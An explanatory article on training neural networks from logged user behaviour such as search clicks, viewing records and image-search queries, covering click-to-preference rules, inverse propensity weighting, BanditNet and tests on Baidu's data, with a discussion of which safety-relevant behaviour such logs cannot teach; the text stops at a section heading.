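# Training large neural networks on recorded behaviour, and what such records cannot teach about safety

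## What training on recorded behaviour means

Implicit supervision means training a machine-learning system on labels derived from records that were kept for another purpose, showing what people did or what happened next. A search engine stores the links people click, a bank stores the payments its customers dispute, and a code editor stores the suggestions a programmer accepts. Few of these people intend to train a machine. Search engineers began training systems on clicks in the early 2000s, and by 2025 and 2026 developers were training coding models and chatbots on the responses of live users.

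Training on recorded behaviour is a variant of supervised learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network may have billions of them. In supervised learning, the developer starts with inputs already paired with the right outputs. *The New Associationism* (2026) gives the standard example of images labelled "cat" or "non-cat". A training program compares the network's output for each image with the label, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times.

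People have to write those labels, and a large network needs a great many. Microsoft's project description *Learning with Weak Supervision* lists the need for labelled data among the largest bottlenecks in training deep networks, because annotation at scale may cost too much or privacy rules may keep annotators from seeing the data. Web search researchers faced this problem early. According to *Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (2020), they needed so much data to train deep networks to rank search results that they turned to either clicks or the output of an older ranking formula.

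### Situation, action, consequence

Each entry in a log records a situation x, the action a taken in it, and the observed consequence r, written as a triple (x, a, r). Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe a news site this way, with x as what the site knows about a reader, a as the list of articles it recommends, and r as the number of those articles the reader then reads.

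The human behaviour can be either a or r. On the news site, the machine acts and a person responds, so a network can learn to predict the person's response r from x and the machine's action a. In a driving log, the person acts, so a network can learn to predict the driver's action a from x and may never use r. Both count as implicit supervision, although they can go wrong in different ways.

This example uses five rows of an invented search log. The letters stand for web pages, and rows 4 and 5 come from the same person, a minute apart.

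| Row | Query (x) | Results, top to bottom (a) | Click (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | renew passport | A, B, C | B |
| 2 | renew passport | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | renew passport | A, B, C | C |
| 4 | soft boiled egg time | D, E, F | none |
| 5 | soft boiled egg minutes | E, G, D | G |

The table records only events, so an engineer has to supply a rule that turns them into labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes a search system named Osmot that uses one such rule, which is that a page someone clicked is probably more relevant than a page the same person saw earlier in the list and passed over. Row 1 then yields one training pair, B over A, for the query *renew passport*. Row 3 yields two, C over A and C over B, and row 5 yields G over E. Osmot also groups successive queries on one topic into a chain, on the assumption that the person is still looking for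 the same information, so G over E also becomes a pair for the wording in row 4, which brings the total to five. A network that scores each page for each query can train on these pairs by raising the score of the preferred page relative to the other.

Row 2 yields no comparison, because A was the top result and the searcher had nothing above it to skip. Under this rule the top result can lose a comparison but never win one, however good the page is. Another engineer might have labelled every clicked page 1 and every other page 0, and got fifteen examples from the same five rows. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) lists click counts, the absence of clicks and reworded queries as raw material for relevance labels.

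Whichever rule the engineer picks, the rows leave out several things. The best page on passport renewal may be a page H that the engine did not show, so no row would contain any information about it. The rows also don't record what people looked at. The searcher in row 1 may have read the summary of C and rejected it, or may have stopped at B. *Query Chains* plots how often people viewed and clicked a result at each rank, and warns that clicks depend on the order of the results, so a click is doubtful evidence of relevance in any absolute sense. Position bias is the tendency of higher-placed items to get more clicks because more people see them.

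The records also don't show what happened after the click. The person in row 1 may have found the right form on page B or closed the page in irritation. An empty click column is ambiguous too. If row 4 stood alone, it could mean that the searcher read the cooking time in the summary of D and left satisfied.

*Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) reports that the public data set the Chinese search company Baidu released from its own engine includes each result's position, title, abstract, media type and height on the screen in pixels. These details help in estimating what a searcher saw, but they do little to establish whether the page was useful.

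The same difficulty turns up wherever people consume things and do not comment on them. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone. They point out that a purchase may be a gift, that a viewer may have fallen asleep in front of the set, and that someone who did not watch a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Their answer was to split each record into a guess and a degree of trust in the guess. Let r be the number of times a user watched a show in full, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. Any r above zero becomes a preference of 1, and r = 0 becomes a preference of 0. Each preference then gets a confidence

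c = 1 + αr,

which sets how heavily an error on that record counts in training. With α = 40, a value that worked well in their experiments, the partly watched show has a confidence of 29, a show watched twice has 81, and an unwatched show has 1. The model therefore treats an unwatched show as a dislike, but one that it can get wrong at little cost.

This accounts for uncertainty about the guess but does not remove it. Some companies have measured how inaccurate such guesses can be. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that appeared inside the video feed and asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3% when compared with the answers, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they identified as true interests were. The figure is Meta's own and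 comes from people willing to answer a survey, although the company weighted the answers to correct for that.

### Paid raters, next words and thumbs-up buttons

An explicit label is a judgement from someone the developer asked to judge, such as a paid rater. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, annotators compare answers while following written guidelines, and the developer trains a network to predict their verdicts. A rater can judge an answer that no live system would have given, and the developer can change the guidelines when the verdicts come out wrong. Neither is possible with a log. However, a rater does not need the answer for a task of their own, as a user does.

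Click labels and expert labels can differ sharply. Baidu's data set includes both clicks and expert annotations. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) found that, when scored against the annotations, every click-trained approach it tested did worse than simple baselines such as BM25, an older formula based on matching words. Some of the click-trained models even had the BM25 score among their inputs. Experts and searchers may have wanted somewhat different things, so the result doesn't show that the clicks were wrong.

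Language models get most of their early training by predicting the next word of a text, which also needs no annotator because the label is the word that comes next. *The New Associationism* places methods of this kind close to ordinary supervised learning, since a trivial transformation of the raw data produces the labels. The distinction from implicit supervision is slightly blurred, because a text is also a record of something people do. The useful difference is whether the data includes an outcome. A page of medical advice supplies a next word at every position but doesn't record whether the reader got better.

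Information retrieval and recommender research have long classed thumbs-up buttons as explicit feedback. Hu and colleagues do so for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on TiVo video recorders, and *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) does the same for up-vote and down-vote buttons in search. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, distinguish the two kinds of feedback by intention. Explicit feedback is a deliberate assessment, while implicit feedback covers actions that people perform for other reasons. They say that people confuse the two because a thumbs-up records only a yes, and most algorithms for implicit feedback work on data of that kind, so the button gets called implicit too.

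Chatbot researchers define implicit feedback differently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, call heart-emoji reactions "implicit signals from users". Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, call thumbs ratings explicit and reserve "implicit" for signals such as mouse movements and gaze. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the term for feedback drawn from the conversation itself, such as a follow-up message showing that the user wanted clarification.

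By the test of intention, the older usage is right to call a thumbs-up explicit. But a thumbs-up differs from a paid rating in ways that matter for training, and in those respects it is like any other r in a log. Nobody assigned the user that answer to judge, only users who feel like pressing the button do so, and the judgement covers only the answer the chatbot gave.

Behaviour that looks passive can also be intentional. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many of them clicked or skipped on purpose to steer their feeds. In the paper's opening vignette, a user skips quickly past videos she normally enjoys, hoping to get something different. Labelling her skip as dislike would be wrong, but recognising it as a request for variety would require knowing what she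 was thinking. Interviews with 34 people cannot establish how common this is, but they do show that some people act to steer the system even when the record of their behaviour is kept for another purpose.

### Why logs suited large networks

A better product draws more users, whose behaviour becomes more training data for improving the product. Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns* describes this loop for Amazon's voice assistant. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), which summarises the engineers' own account, reports that by 2016 YouTube's recommendation models had about one billion parameters and trained on hundreds of billions of examples. By contrast, Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 interactions from 59 people, whom they paid to question chatbots and rate the answers while a webcam tracked their eyes.

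The second attraction is price, because one more example costs almost nothing once a service is running and storing its records. In *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) argued that logs could allow deep networks to be trained on orders of magnitude more data, and showed that a standard image network could learn to recognise objects from logged feedback, without conventionally labelled images. Asking users directly does not scale as well. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings annoy people.

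Logged requests also come from real users. Annotators work through prompts that somebody chose for them, and Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. A log contains misspelt queries, requests made at odd hours and subjects people would not raise in front of an annotator, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. This holds for the x in the triple but not for the a.

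### The action not taken

The logging policy is the system or person that chose the actions in a log. It can be an old ranking formula, a bank's fraud rules, a doctor or a driver. The probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, written π₀(a | x), is the action's propensity. If a search engine answers the query *renew passport* by putting page A on top 95 times in 100 and page B on top the other five, those two actions have propensities of 0.95 and 0.05. Researchers also use "propensity" for the chance that a person saw an item. If four searchers in ten look as far down as the third result, an item in that place has a propensity of 0.4.

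All such data has a basic gap, because a log shows only the consequence of the action taken. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) writes the possible consequences for one person as a row Y(1), …, Y(m), one for each of m available actions. The log contains exactly one of them. By contrast, the label "cat" on a picture determines whether each possible answer is right, so "dog", "car" and "teapot" must all be wrong. If instead a network guesses "dog" and the log records only that the user was unhappy, the right answer could still be anything except "dog".

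Swaminathan and Joachims conclude from this that the log is biased, because the actions the old system favoured take up most of it, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on actions the system did not take. Engineers who know the propensities can correct for the bias by giving more weight to records of rarely taken actions. Incompleteness is harder to correct, because if the logging policy never takes an action, that action's propensity is zero and there is no record to reweight. In some such cases, learning stays suboptimal even as the log grows without limit. The practical remedy is to collect new data, for example through an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a system and records what happens under each. This is acceptable for testing a page layout, but much less so when the untried action is to approve a payment that looks fraudulent.

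Weighting still assumes that the logging policy depends only on the features in the record. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) states this requirement and acknowledges that nobody can check it from the data. A doctor who orders a test because the patient looks grey, when the file holds only age and blood pressure, violates this requirement.

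### Where safety comes in

Behaviour is safety-relevant if getting it wrong can harm people. The main examples are refusing a dangerous request, telling someone an unwelcome truth, avoiding a rare accident, and accepting correction, which for an AI system means letting people stop or change it. A company would like its networks to learn all four, and logs are its cheapest and largest source of training data.

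Each part of the triple (situation, action and consequence) gives a reason to doubt that the records can teach safety. The situation may hardly ever occur, as with the accident. The logging policy may never have taken the safe action, which then has a propensity of zero. Or the recorded consequence may be for the wrong person. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and is refused will probably leave annoyed, and the log will include that annoyance but nothing about whoever the refusal protected. Han and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their chatbot data, where a network trained on heart reactions sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

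Logs may still be able to teach safe conduct. Drivers brake for pedestrians, banks block stolen cards, and programmers reject bad code, and all of these actions leave records. How much a network can learn from them has to be tested, and developers have tried it in search, image recognition, recommendation, the scoring of fraud, credit and medical need, driving, coding and chatbots. The question for each is which safety-relevant behaviour the network could have learned from its log, and which it could not have learned from a log of any size.

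## Search clicks as labels for ranking networks

A search engine usually answers a query in two steps. A retrieval algorithm picks candidate pages from a large collection, and a ranking function then puts them in order. Engineers once wrote ranking functions by hand. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* explains that this became impractical as the number of measurements on each query and page grew, reaching 136 in one public data set and 700 in another, so engineers began to learn the function from examples. Agrawal, Halverson and colleagues (2009), in *Generating Labels from Clicks*, describe how human judges supplied those examples by looking at a query and a web address and awarding a grade such as "Perfect" or "Excellent". Clicks could replace the judges if someone could work out what a click meant.

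### Clicks as preferences

In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed the rule applied earlier to the invented passport searches, which ranks a clicked page above the skipped pages that appeared higher in the results. Because the rule compares pages without labelling any of them good, it still works when all the results are bad and the searcher clicks the least useless link.

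The rule depends on which results people look at. *Query Chains*, which Joachims wrote with Filip Radlinski in 2005, draws on an eye-tracking study in which 36 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. The students generally read the results from the top down and usually looked at one summary below the link they clicked. They looked at the first two summaries about equally often, yet clicked the first far more. This may be partly because Google had ranked the better result first, but some of the difference is probably position bias, which makes a click a poor measure of relevance. Comparing the clicked page with the pages above it avoids part of this problem, because the searcher had probably seen those pages and rejected them despite their better position.

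Radlinski and Joachims then checked the rule with 16 more searchers. Five judges ranked the pages these searchers had encountered by relevance, seeing them in random order and without Google's summaries. Where a judge had a definite preference, the click rule matched it 78.2% of the time (plus or minus 5.6 points). Guessing would have matched half the time, and two judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. Radlinski and Joachims also tested the opposite inference, that a clicked first result is more relevant than an unclicked second one. It matched the judges' preferences 63.4% of the time, but the margin was 16.5 points, so it may have been no better than guessing.

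Agrawal and colleagues combined many searchers' clicks and skips into a weighted graph with arrows between pages, then looked for the best way to divide the pages into grades. With two grades, an exact solution takes time proportional to the size of the graph. With more, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast exact method, so they used approximations. On real logs, the resulting grades matched those of a panel of judges, especially where the judges agreed with one another.

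Almost every comparison the rule produces prefers a lower result to a higher one, so a learning program can satisfy nearly all of them by reversing the list. To prevent this, Radlinski and Joachims constrained their ranking function, which added up weighted features of each page. Of these features, 28 recorded the page's place in the original ranking, and their weights had to stay above a fixed positive minimum. A page could move above another only if the clicks provided enough evidence to outweigh the original order. Training therefore relied partly on searchers' clicks and partly on an assumption that the existing engine was mostly right.

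### Reformulated queries

Clicks on a list of search results cannot label the right page if the list omits it. One visitor to Cornell's library search typed "NDLF", looking for the website of the National Digital Library Foundation, and got only notes of staff meetings. The foundation's site probably did not contain those four letters. The visitor then tried other queries. If one of those leads to a click, the clicked page can also serve as a label for "NDLF". Later clicks can label misspelled queries in the same way, since people who typed "Lexis Nexus" often searched for "Lexis Nexis" next.

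This requires a way to tell which queries belong together. *Query Chains* grouped queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour. When the authors checked the pairings by hand on five weeks of logs, 91.6% were right. A trained classifier was 94.3% accurate, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra computing.

A user's next query often makes clear what a missing click means. When the earlier query got no click and a later one did, preferring the page clicked later to the top two results of the earlier query agreed with the judges 84.5% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other. When the earlier query had also got a click, preferring the page clicked later to the results skipped earlier agreed with the judges only 68% of the time.

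The library's engine recorded a small log between June and December 2004, with 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks. The researchers extracted 120,134 comparisons from it, more than 60% of which depended on chains. To test the result, they mixed two rankings into one list, so that neither had better positions on average, and counted which ranking's pages attracted more clicks. The ranking trained with chains beat the engine's original ranking on 392 queries, lost on 239 and tied on 579. It beat a ranking trained without chains on 211 queries, lost on 160 and tied on 855.

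People differ in patience and care, and a library's visitors may be unusual in both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* explored this with 4,000 simulated searchers in each round, whose judgement of the summaries could be made less accurate. At its four noise levels, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the extracted comparisons were wrong. Learning improved the ranking at every level, although by less as the noise rose. The simulation also shows that click data, unlike a fixed set of labelled pictures, change once the engine adopts the learned ranking, because searchers are then responding to a different list.

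### The first neural rankers

All the ranking functions described so far were simple weighted sums. Neural networks had the potential to match a query with a page that used different words for the same thing. This is difficult because someone searching for "pittsburgh hotel" may accept a page about a Pittsburgh motel but will probably reject one about a hotel in Boston. A network needs many examples to learn which substitutions searchers accept, and click logs could supply those examples.

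The Deep Structured Semantic Model (DSSM), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2013, breaks words into groups of three letters and feeds them through neural networks that turn the query and the page title into two lists of numbers. The similarity of these lists, s, is the page's score. For training, each clicked title D⁺ competes against some unclicked titles for the same query Q, through a formula called a softmax:

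P(D⁺ | Q) = exp(γ s(Q, D⁺)) / Σ exp(γ s(Q, D)).

The sum runs over the clicked title and the unclicked titles, and γ is a constant that sharpens differences. Suppose γ is 5, the clicked title has a similarity of 0.6, and two unclicked titles have 0.4 and 0.2. The clicked title then gets a probability of about 0.67. Training adjusts the networks to push that probability towards 1, which pulls the query closer to the clicked title and away from the others. The formula works equally well when the clicked item is an image. It also treats an unclicked title as a wrong answer, even if the searcher never saw it.

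Xiong, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Neural Ad-hoc Ranking with Kernel Pooling*, used a log much larger than Cornell's, with 35 million search sessions from Sogou, a Chinese search engine. The sessions covered 96,229 distinct queries, and the researchers set aside 1,000 frequent ones for testing. They based their labels on click-through rates, the share of a page's appearances that led to a click. Two pages became a training pair when one had a higher rate than the other for the same query.

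Their network, K-NRM, gives every word a list of 300 adjustable numbers and measures the similarity between each query word and each title word. It then counts matches at eleven levels of similarity. One counter, or kernel, registers exact matches, and ten others register near matches around levels from 0.9 down to −0.9. For a kernel centred on μ with width σ, a word pair with similarity m adds

exp(−(m − μ)² / 2σ²)

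to the count. With μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, a pair at exactly 0.7 adds 1, while an exact match adds only about 0.01. A final layer weighs the eleven counts and produces the page's score. Because the kernels are smooth functions, the training program can pass corrections back through them to the word lists themselves, so the clicks change which words the network treats as similar.

The table compares K-NRM with three other methods. The first two columns show NDCG, which is higher when a ranking puts highly graded pages first and equals 1 for a perfect order. Here it is calculated for the top result only. The last column shows the average of one divided by the rank of the clicked page, over sessions with a single click.

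| Ranker | Grades from the training click model | Grades from another click model | Single clicked page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.142 | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| Coordinate ascent (hand-made features) | 0.159 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| CDSSM (a later version of DSSM) | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| K-NRM | 0.264 | 0.298 | 0.338 |

CDSSM had almost 11 million parameters and was trained on the same log, yet it did worse than the coordinate-ascent ranker, which had only 21. A large network and millions of clicks were evidently not enough. K-NRM's own advantage mostly disappeared when Xiong and colleagues kept its word lists fixed at values learned from ordinary text, in which words that appear in similar contexts count as similar. Training on ordinary text had placed China Unicom and China Mobile, two rival phone companies, close together. Training on clicks moved them apart, because someone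 looking for one company rarely wants the other. With 2,000 training sessions, K-NRM did worse than coordinate ascent, but 32,000 were enough for it to do better on the single-click test.

These gains are less conclusive because every test label also came from clicks. The second click model was a reasonable substitute for expert grades, since it had matched them closely on an earlier sample of Sogou's log. The training labels had a more basic weakness, because a page's click-through rate depends on its position as well as its content, and K-NRM's labels did not separate the two.

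### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Suppose pages A and B each appear in 100 searches. A is at the top, where every searcher looks, and gets 80 clicks. B is lower down, where only 30% of searchers look, and gets 30 clicks. Only about 30 people saw B, and all of them clicked. Dividing each page's clicks by its propensity, here the chance that a searcher looked at it, gives 80 / 1 = 80 for A and 30 / 0.3 = 100 for B, which ranks B above A.

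This is inverse propensity weighting, an idea from statistics that Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied to search clicks. Let r be 1 if a page is relevant to a particular searcher and 0 if it is not. Let o be 1 if the searcher looks at the page, which happens with probability p. In the simplest model people click exactly when they look at a page and find it relevant, so the click is c = o × r. The average value of o is p, and the average of the weighted click is therefore

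E[c / p] = (p × r) / p = r.

Weighting the clicks cancels the effect of a page's position in the results. A single weighted click is still an unreliable measure of a page's relevance, but the errors average out over many searches.

Training looks for the ranking function with the lowest total penalty, where each click's penalty is the clicked page's rank in the new ordering divided by its propensity in the old one. In the example, placing A first and B second gives 80 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 280, and placing B first gives 80 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 260, so B goes first. Without dividing by propensity, the totals are 140 and 190, and A stays on top. Results without clicks add nothing to the total, so the method doesn't require guessing whether a searcher rejected a page or failed to notice it.

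Propensity weighting also suits rare queries and searches through a person's own files, because it uses each click separately. Earlier statistical models of clicking could correct for position too, but to grade a page they usually needed many people to type the same query.

People also click on things by mistake. Suppose a searcher who looks at a relevant page clicks with probability ε₊, and one who looks at an irrelevant page clicks with the lower probability ε₋. The average weighted click then becomes (ε₊ − ε₋)r + ε₋. This no longer equals the relevance r, but a relevant page still scores higher than an irrelevant one, so with enough data the best ranking stays the best. The argument requires both probabilities to be the same at every rank. Joachims and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail, since searchers who trust an engine may think better of a page just because it is at the top.

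The paper estimates the propensities with a small live experiment that swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen lower position. If a page gets 80 clicks in first place and 24 in third place over the same number of searches, third place has 0.3 times the propensity of first, because the page itself didn't change. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same number leaves the order of the rankings unchanged. Some users see a worse list while the experiment runs.

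A wrong estimate makes the correction too weak or too strong. An engineer who believed that half of all searchers looked at B would credit it with 60 clicks and leave A on top, repeating the old mistake in a milder form. One who believed that only 10% looked would credit B with 300 clicks and vastly overrate it. In the paper's simulations, overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than no correction, but underestimating them could do harm because a tiny propensity gives one click an enormous weight. At p = 0.01, one accidental click counts as much as 100 clicks at the top. A common safeguard called clipping replaces any propensity below a chosen threshold with the threshold itself, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias.

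Clipping cannot help when a page's propensity is zero, because a page that nobody sees gets no clicks to reweight. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only if searchers had some chance of seeing every relevant page, which an engine can arrange by occasionally moving low-ranked results up.

Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on artificial clicks. They took queries that experts had graded for Yahoo and generated clicks from a model in which a result at rank 10 had a 10% chance of being seen. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted learner approached the quality of one trained on all the expert grades. The unweighted learner hardly improved, because the additional clicks had the same bias. On small data sets the unweighted learner did better, because weighting made the other learner erratic.

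They then tried it on a working search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks for training and seven days of swaps to estimate the propensities. In a live comparison using mixed lists like Cornell's, the weighted ranking beat the unweighted one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the engine's hand-made ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. This is evidence that the correction can work, although it comes from one specialised engine and a few thousand clicks. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) restates the theoretical claim that a model trained on weighted clicks converges to the one that true relevance labels would have produced.

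### BanditNet

The method above trained a linear function. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* extended the idea to deep networks with a training objective called BanditNet. "Bandit" feedback is the field's name for learning only the outcome of the action taken, like a gambler who sees the payout of one slot machine at a time. The network gives each action a in situation x a probability π(a | x), and the log supplies the action taken, its propensity π₀(a | x) and a loss δ that is larger when the outcome was worse. The obvious estimate of how badly the new network would have done is the average over the log of

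δ × π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

A flexible network can score well on this estimate without learning to choose good actions. If a wrong action has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the network can bring the estimate to zero by giving no probability to any logged action, right or wrong. It then appears perfect because the log contains nothing about the actions it chooses instead. The authors call this propensity overfitting. They correct for it by dividing the estimate by the average of the ratio π / π₀, which should be close to 1 and falls towards zero if the network gives the logged actions little probability.

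Ordinary training methods handle a fraction of this kind badly, because they work through small batches of examples and neither average is known until the end. The authors therefore rewrote the problem. The training program subtracts a constant λ from every loss and minimises the average of

(δ − λ) × π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

It does this for several values of λ and keeps the solution with the lowest corrected estimate. With λ = 0.9, a right logged action has an adjusted loss of −0.9 and a wrong one has 0.1, so repeating right actions lowers the network's total adjusted loss, while repeating wrong ones raises it slightly.

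The test of BanditNet used an artificial log made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images. A deliberately mediocre program guessed what each picture showed and was wrong about 49% of the time. The network was trained on each guess, its propensity and whether it was right, but was never given the correct label when the guess was wrong. Its error rate on new pictures fell from 13% to 8.2% as the number of logged guesses grew, and approached that of the same network trained on full labels. With λ = 0, it did worse than the mediocre program.

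A network can therefore learn to do much better than the system that produced its log. But the test had two important advantages that a click log lacks. The authors knew every propensity exactly because they had written the guessing program, and the outcome recorded whether the guess was correct.

### Baidu's log and the dispute over correction

For years researchers tested click corrections mostly on artificial clicks, because search companies seldom released real ones. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* points out that these clicks usually come from a position-based model, in which the chance of a click is the chance that the searcher looks at a result multiplied by the chance that they find it relevant. Many corrections assume the same model, so such a test shows that a method can undo a distortion whose formula it already contains. The paper warns that methods may perform worse than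 expected when real searchers do not behave as the model assumes.

The Baidu data set mentioned earlier allowed a tougher test. It covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and includes expert grades for 397,572 query-page pairs. Its creators trained a language model on the clicks with four corrections and found that none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks, though one helped on frequent queries.

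*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) found problems in the experiments behind that result. Putting the graded pages in random order scored about 6.69 on DCG@10, higher than every model in the original comparison. DCG@10 adds up expert grades over the top ten results, giving less weight to lower ones. One method had used position-bias figures built into a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's own data. About a fifth of the entries in the data were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for.

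The authors removed the placeholders and reran the comparison. In one set of experiments, they trained small ranking networks on about 1.8 million sessions, using six correction methods and three uncorrected ones, and scored them on 6,985 graded queries. The corrections improved scores slightly at most and sometimes lowered them. The choice of page features and training objective mattered far more. In another set, they trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million examples. The table shows the language models' DCG@10 scores.

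| Correction | Each result trained on separately | Results compared within a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.251 | 8.478 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6.296 | 7.450 |
| Two-tower model | 7.456 | not tested |
| Dual learning algorithm | not tested | 7.802 |

The two-tower model learns relevance and the effect of position in separate parts of a network and adds them together. The dual learning algorithm estimates relevance and propensity in turn, using each to correct the other. The best language model had no correction, and inverse propensity weighting made both versions worse. In the tests on small networks, every correction that predicted clicks did so better than its uncorrected counterpart, but the corrections did not bring the networks closer to the experts' idea of relevance.

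*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* rejects one possible explanation, that Baidu's users have little position bias to correct. It estimated the bias in four ways, mainly by comparing clicks on the same page at different ranks, and found a strong and similar effect each time. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because Baidu did not move those pages at random, and the authors suspect that it moved them for reasons missing from the log. If a page rose because it suited a particular group of searchers, some of its extra clicks would have come from that fit and not from its higher rank.

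Several explanations are possible. Searchers may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows, and one competition team reported better rankings after including the height and media type of each result. The experts graded pages drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, while the clicks covered only the top ten, so the test included many poor pages unlike anything in the training data. Baidu's existing ranking may already have been so good that clicks could add little. Experts and searchers may also want different things, as suggested earlier.

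These results conflict with the earlier live test less than they seem to, because the conditions differed. The researchers on the scientific search engine measured propensities by randomly swapping results, started from a hand-made ranking and used clicks to judge success. Those working with Baidu's data had to infer the propensities, started from a strong commercial ranking and used expert ratings instead. The evidence for correction is strongest when a search engine's operators can run their own swaps and want to satisfy the people who click. Evidence that correction brings a ranking closer to expert judgement comes mainly from simulations.

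Researchers are still trying to improve their models of searchers. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates propensity for each query instead of each result, and uses 485,342 sessions from the Baidu data for training. It excludes sessions with no click in the top ten, whereas the 2024 study kept them, and they made up more than half of its sample. This choice affects what a network can learn, because a log made up only of clicks omits people who read the answer in a summary and left.

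### What a corrected click measures

Even perfect propensities would recover only the r in the equations, which Joachims and colleagues define as relevance to the individual user. They consider this an advantage over expert grades because experts have to guess what the person behind a query wanted. Relevance to the individual user is an advantage for most searches, but it also limits which safe behaviour a ranking network can learn from clicks.

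Someone who looks up the dose of a medicine chooses a link from its title and summary, before reading the page and without knowing the answer. A page that confidently states the wrong dose may therefore attract more clicks than a cautious page with the right one. If the wrong page sits low in the list, inverse propensity weighting will correctly estimate that more people would have clicked it higher up, and will raise it. Baidu's log also records how long people stayed and whether they came back to the results, which can expose a page that disappointed its readers, but readers who believed the wrong dose had no reason to come back.

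The problem is plainer with dangerous requests. A click on the clearest instructions for making a poison is an accurate label of what the searcher wanted. But the log again contains nothing about the person at risk, so training on a larger log would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

A ranking network can learn caution from clicks when searchers can recognise the danger themselves. If people looking for their bank's website regularly skip a fraudulent copy, those skips become comparisons against it, and the network can learn to rank the copy lower. This works only if most of them can spot the fraud from its title, address and summary.

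Human raters can supply some of the safety information that clicks lack, because a search engine's owner can ask them to check a dose given on a page, or to give a page a low rating even if every searcher wanted it.

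## Search queries and hashtags as labels for image networks

Someone who types "white dog" into an image search and clicks a photograph has unintentionally labelled it. In the 2010s, researchers at Microsoft, Google and Facebook used search queries, hashtags and other web records to train image-recognition systems on far more pictures than annotators could label. The usual alternative was ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection whose standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

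### Clickture

Microsoft built a data set called Clickture from one year of an image search engine's click log. *Clickage* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes each entry as a triad (K, Q, C), meaning that people clicked image K a total of C times after typing query Q. The query becomes a label for the image. The entry (photo 17, "white dog", 12) labels photo 17 as a white dog, and another entry for the same photo might add "samoyed puppy". A label with a higher count is more likely to be right, although position bias can inflate the count. The full set has 212.3 million triads, covering 40 million images and 73.6 million distinct queries.

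These labels were less accurate than ImageNet's but covered much more of what people search for. Hua and colleagues put the precision of ImageNet's labels at 99.7%, but found that those labels overlapped with only 0.01% of the distinct queries in Clickture.

Some of the errors come from how people search. They click strange pictures out of curiosity, and because the engine corrects spelling before it searches, a good picture can be labelled with a misspelt query. Other queries don't describe anything visible. The queries "fun", "crazy", "cool stuff" and the single letter "s" were among the hardest to learn.

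Hua and colleagues trained classifiers for 6,891 queries that each had at least 100 clicked images. They compared training on every clicked image with training only on images that had at least two clicks for the query. The larger, less reliable set almost always gave better results, though the test labels also came from clicks. The researchers then ran 100 of the more accurate classifiers on 5,000 images from a search engine, and the classifiers were right 84% of the time.

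Those classifiers used hand-designed measurements of colour, texture and similar features. *Learning cross space mapping via DNN using large scale click-through logs* (2023) describes a deep network that learned from pixels and queries together, using a public subset with one million images and 23.1 million clicked pairs. Human judges graded relevance for the test set. Microsoft has since withdrawn the data, and its *Clickture* page (2014) cites policies on how long a company may keep user data.

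### JFT-300M

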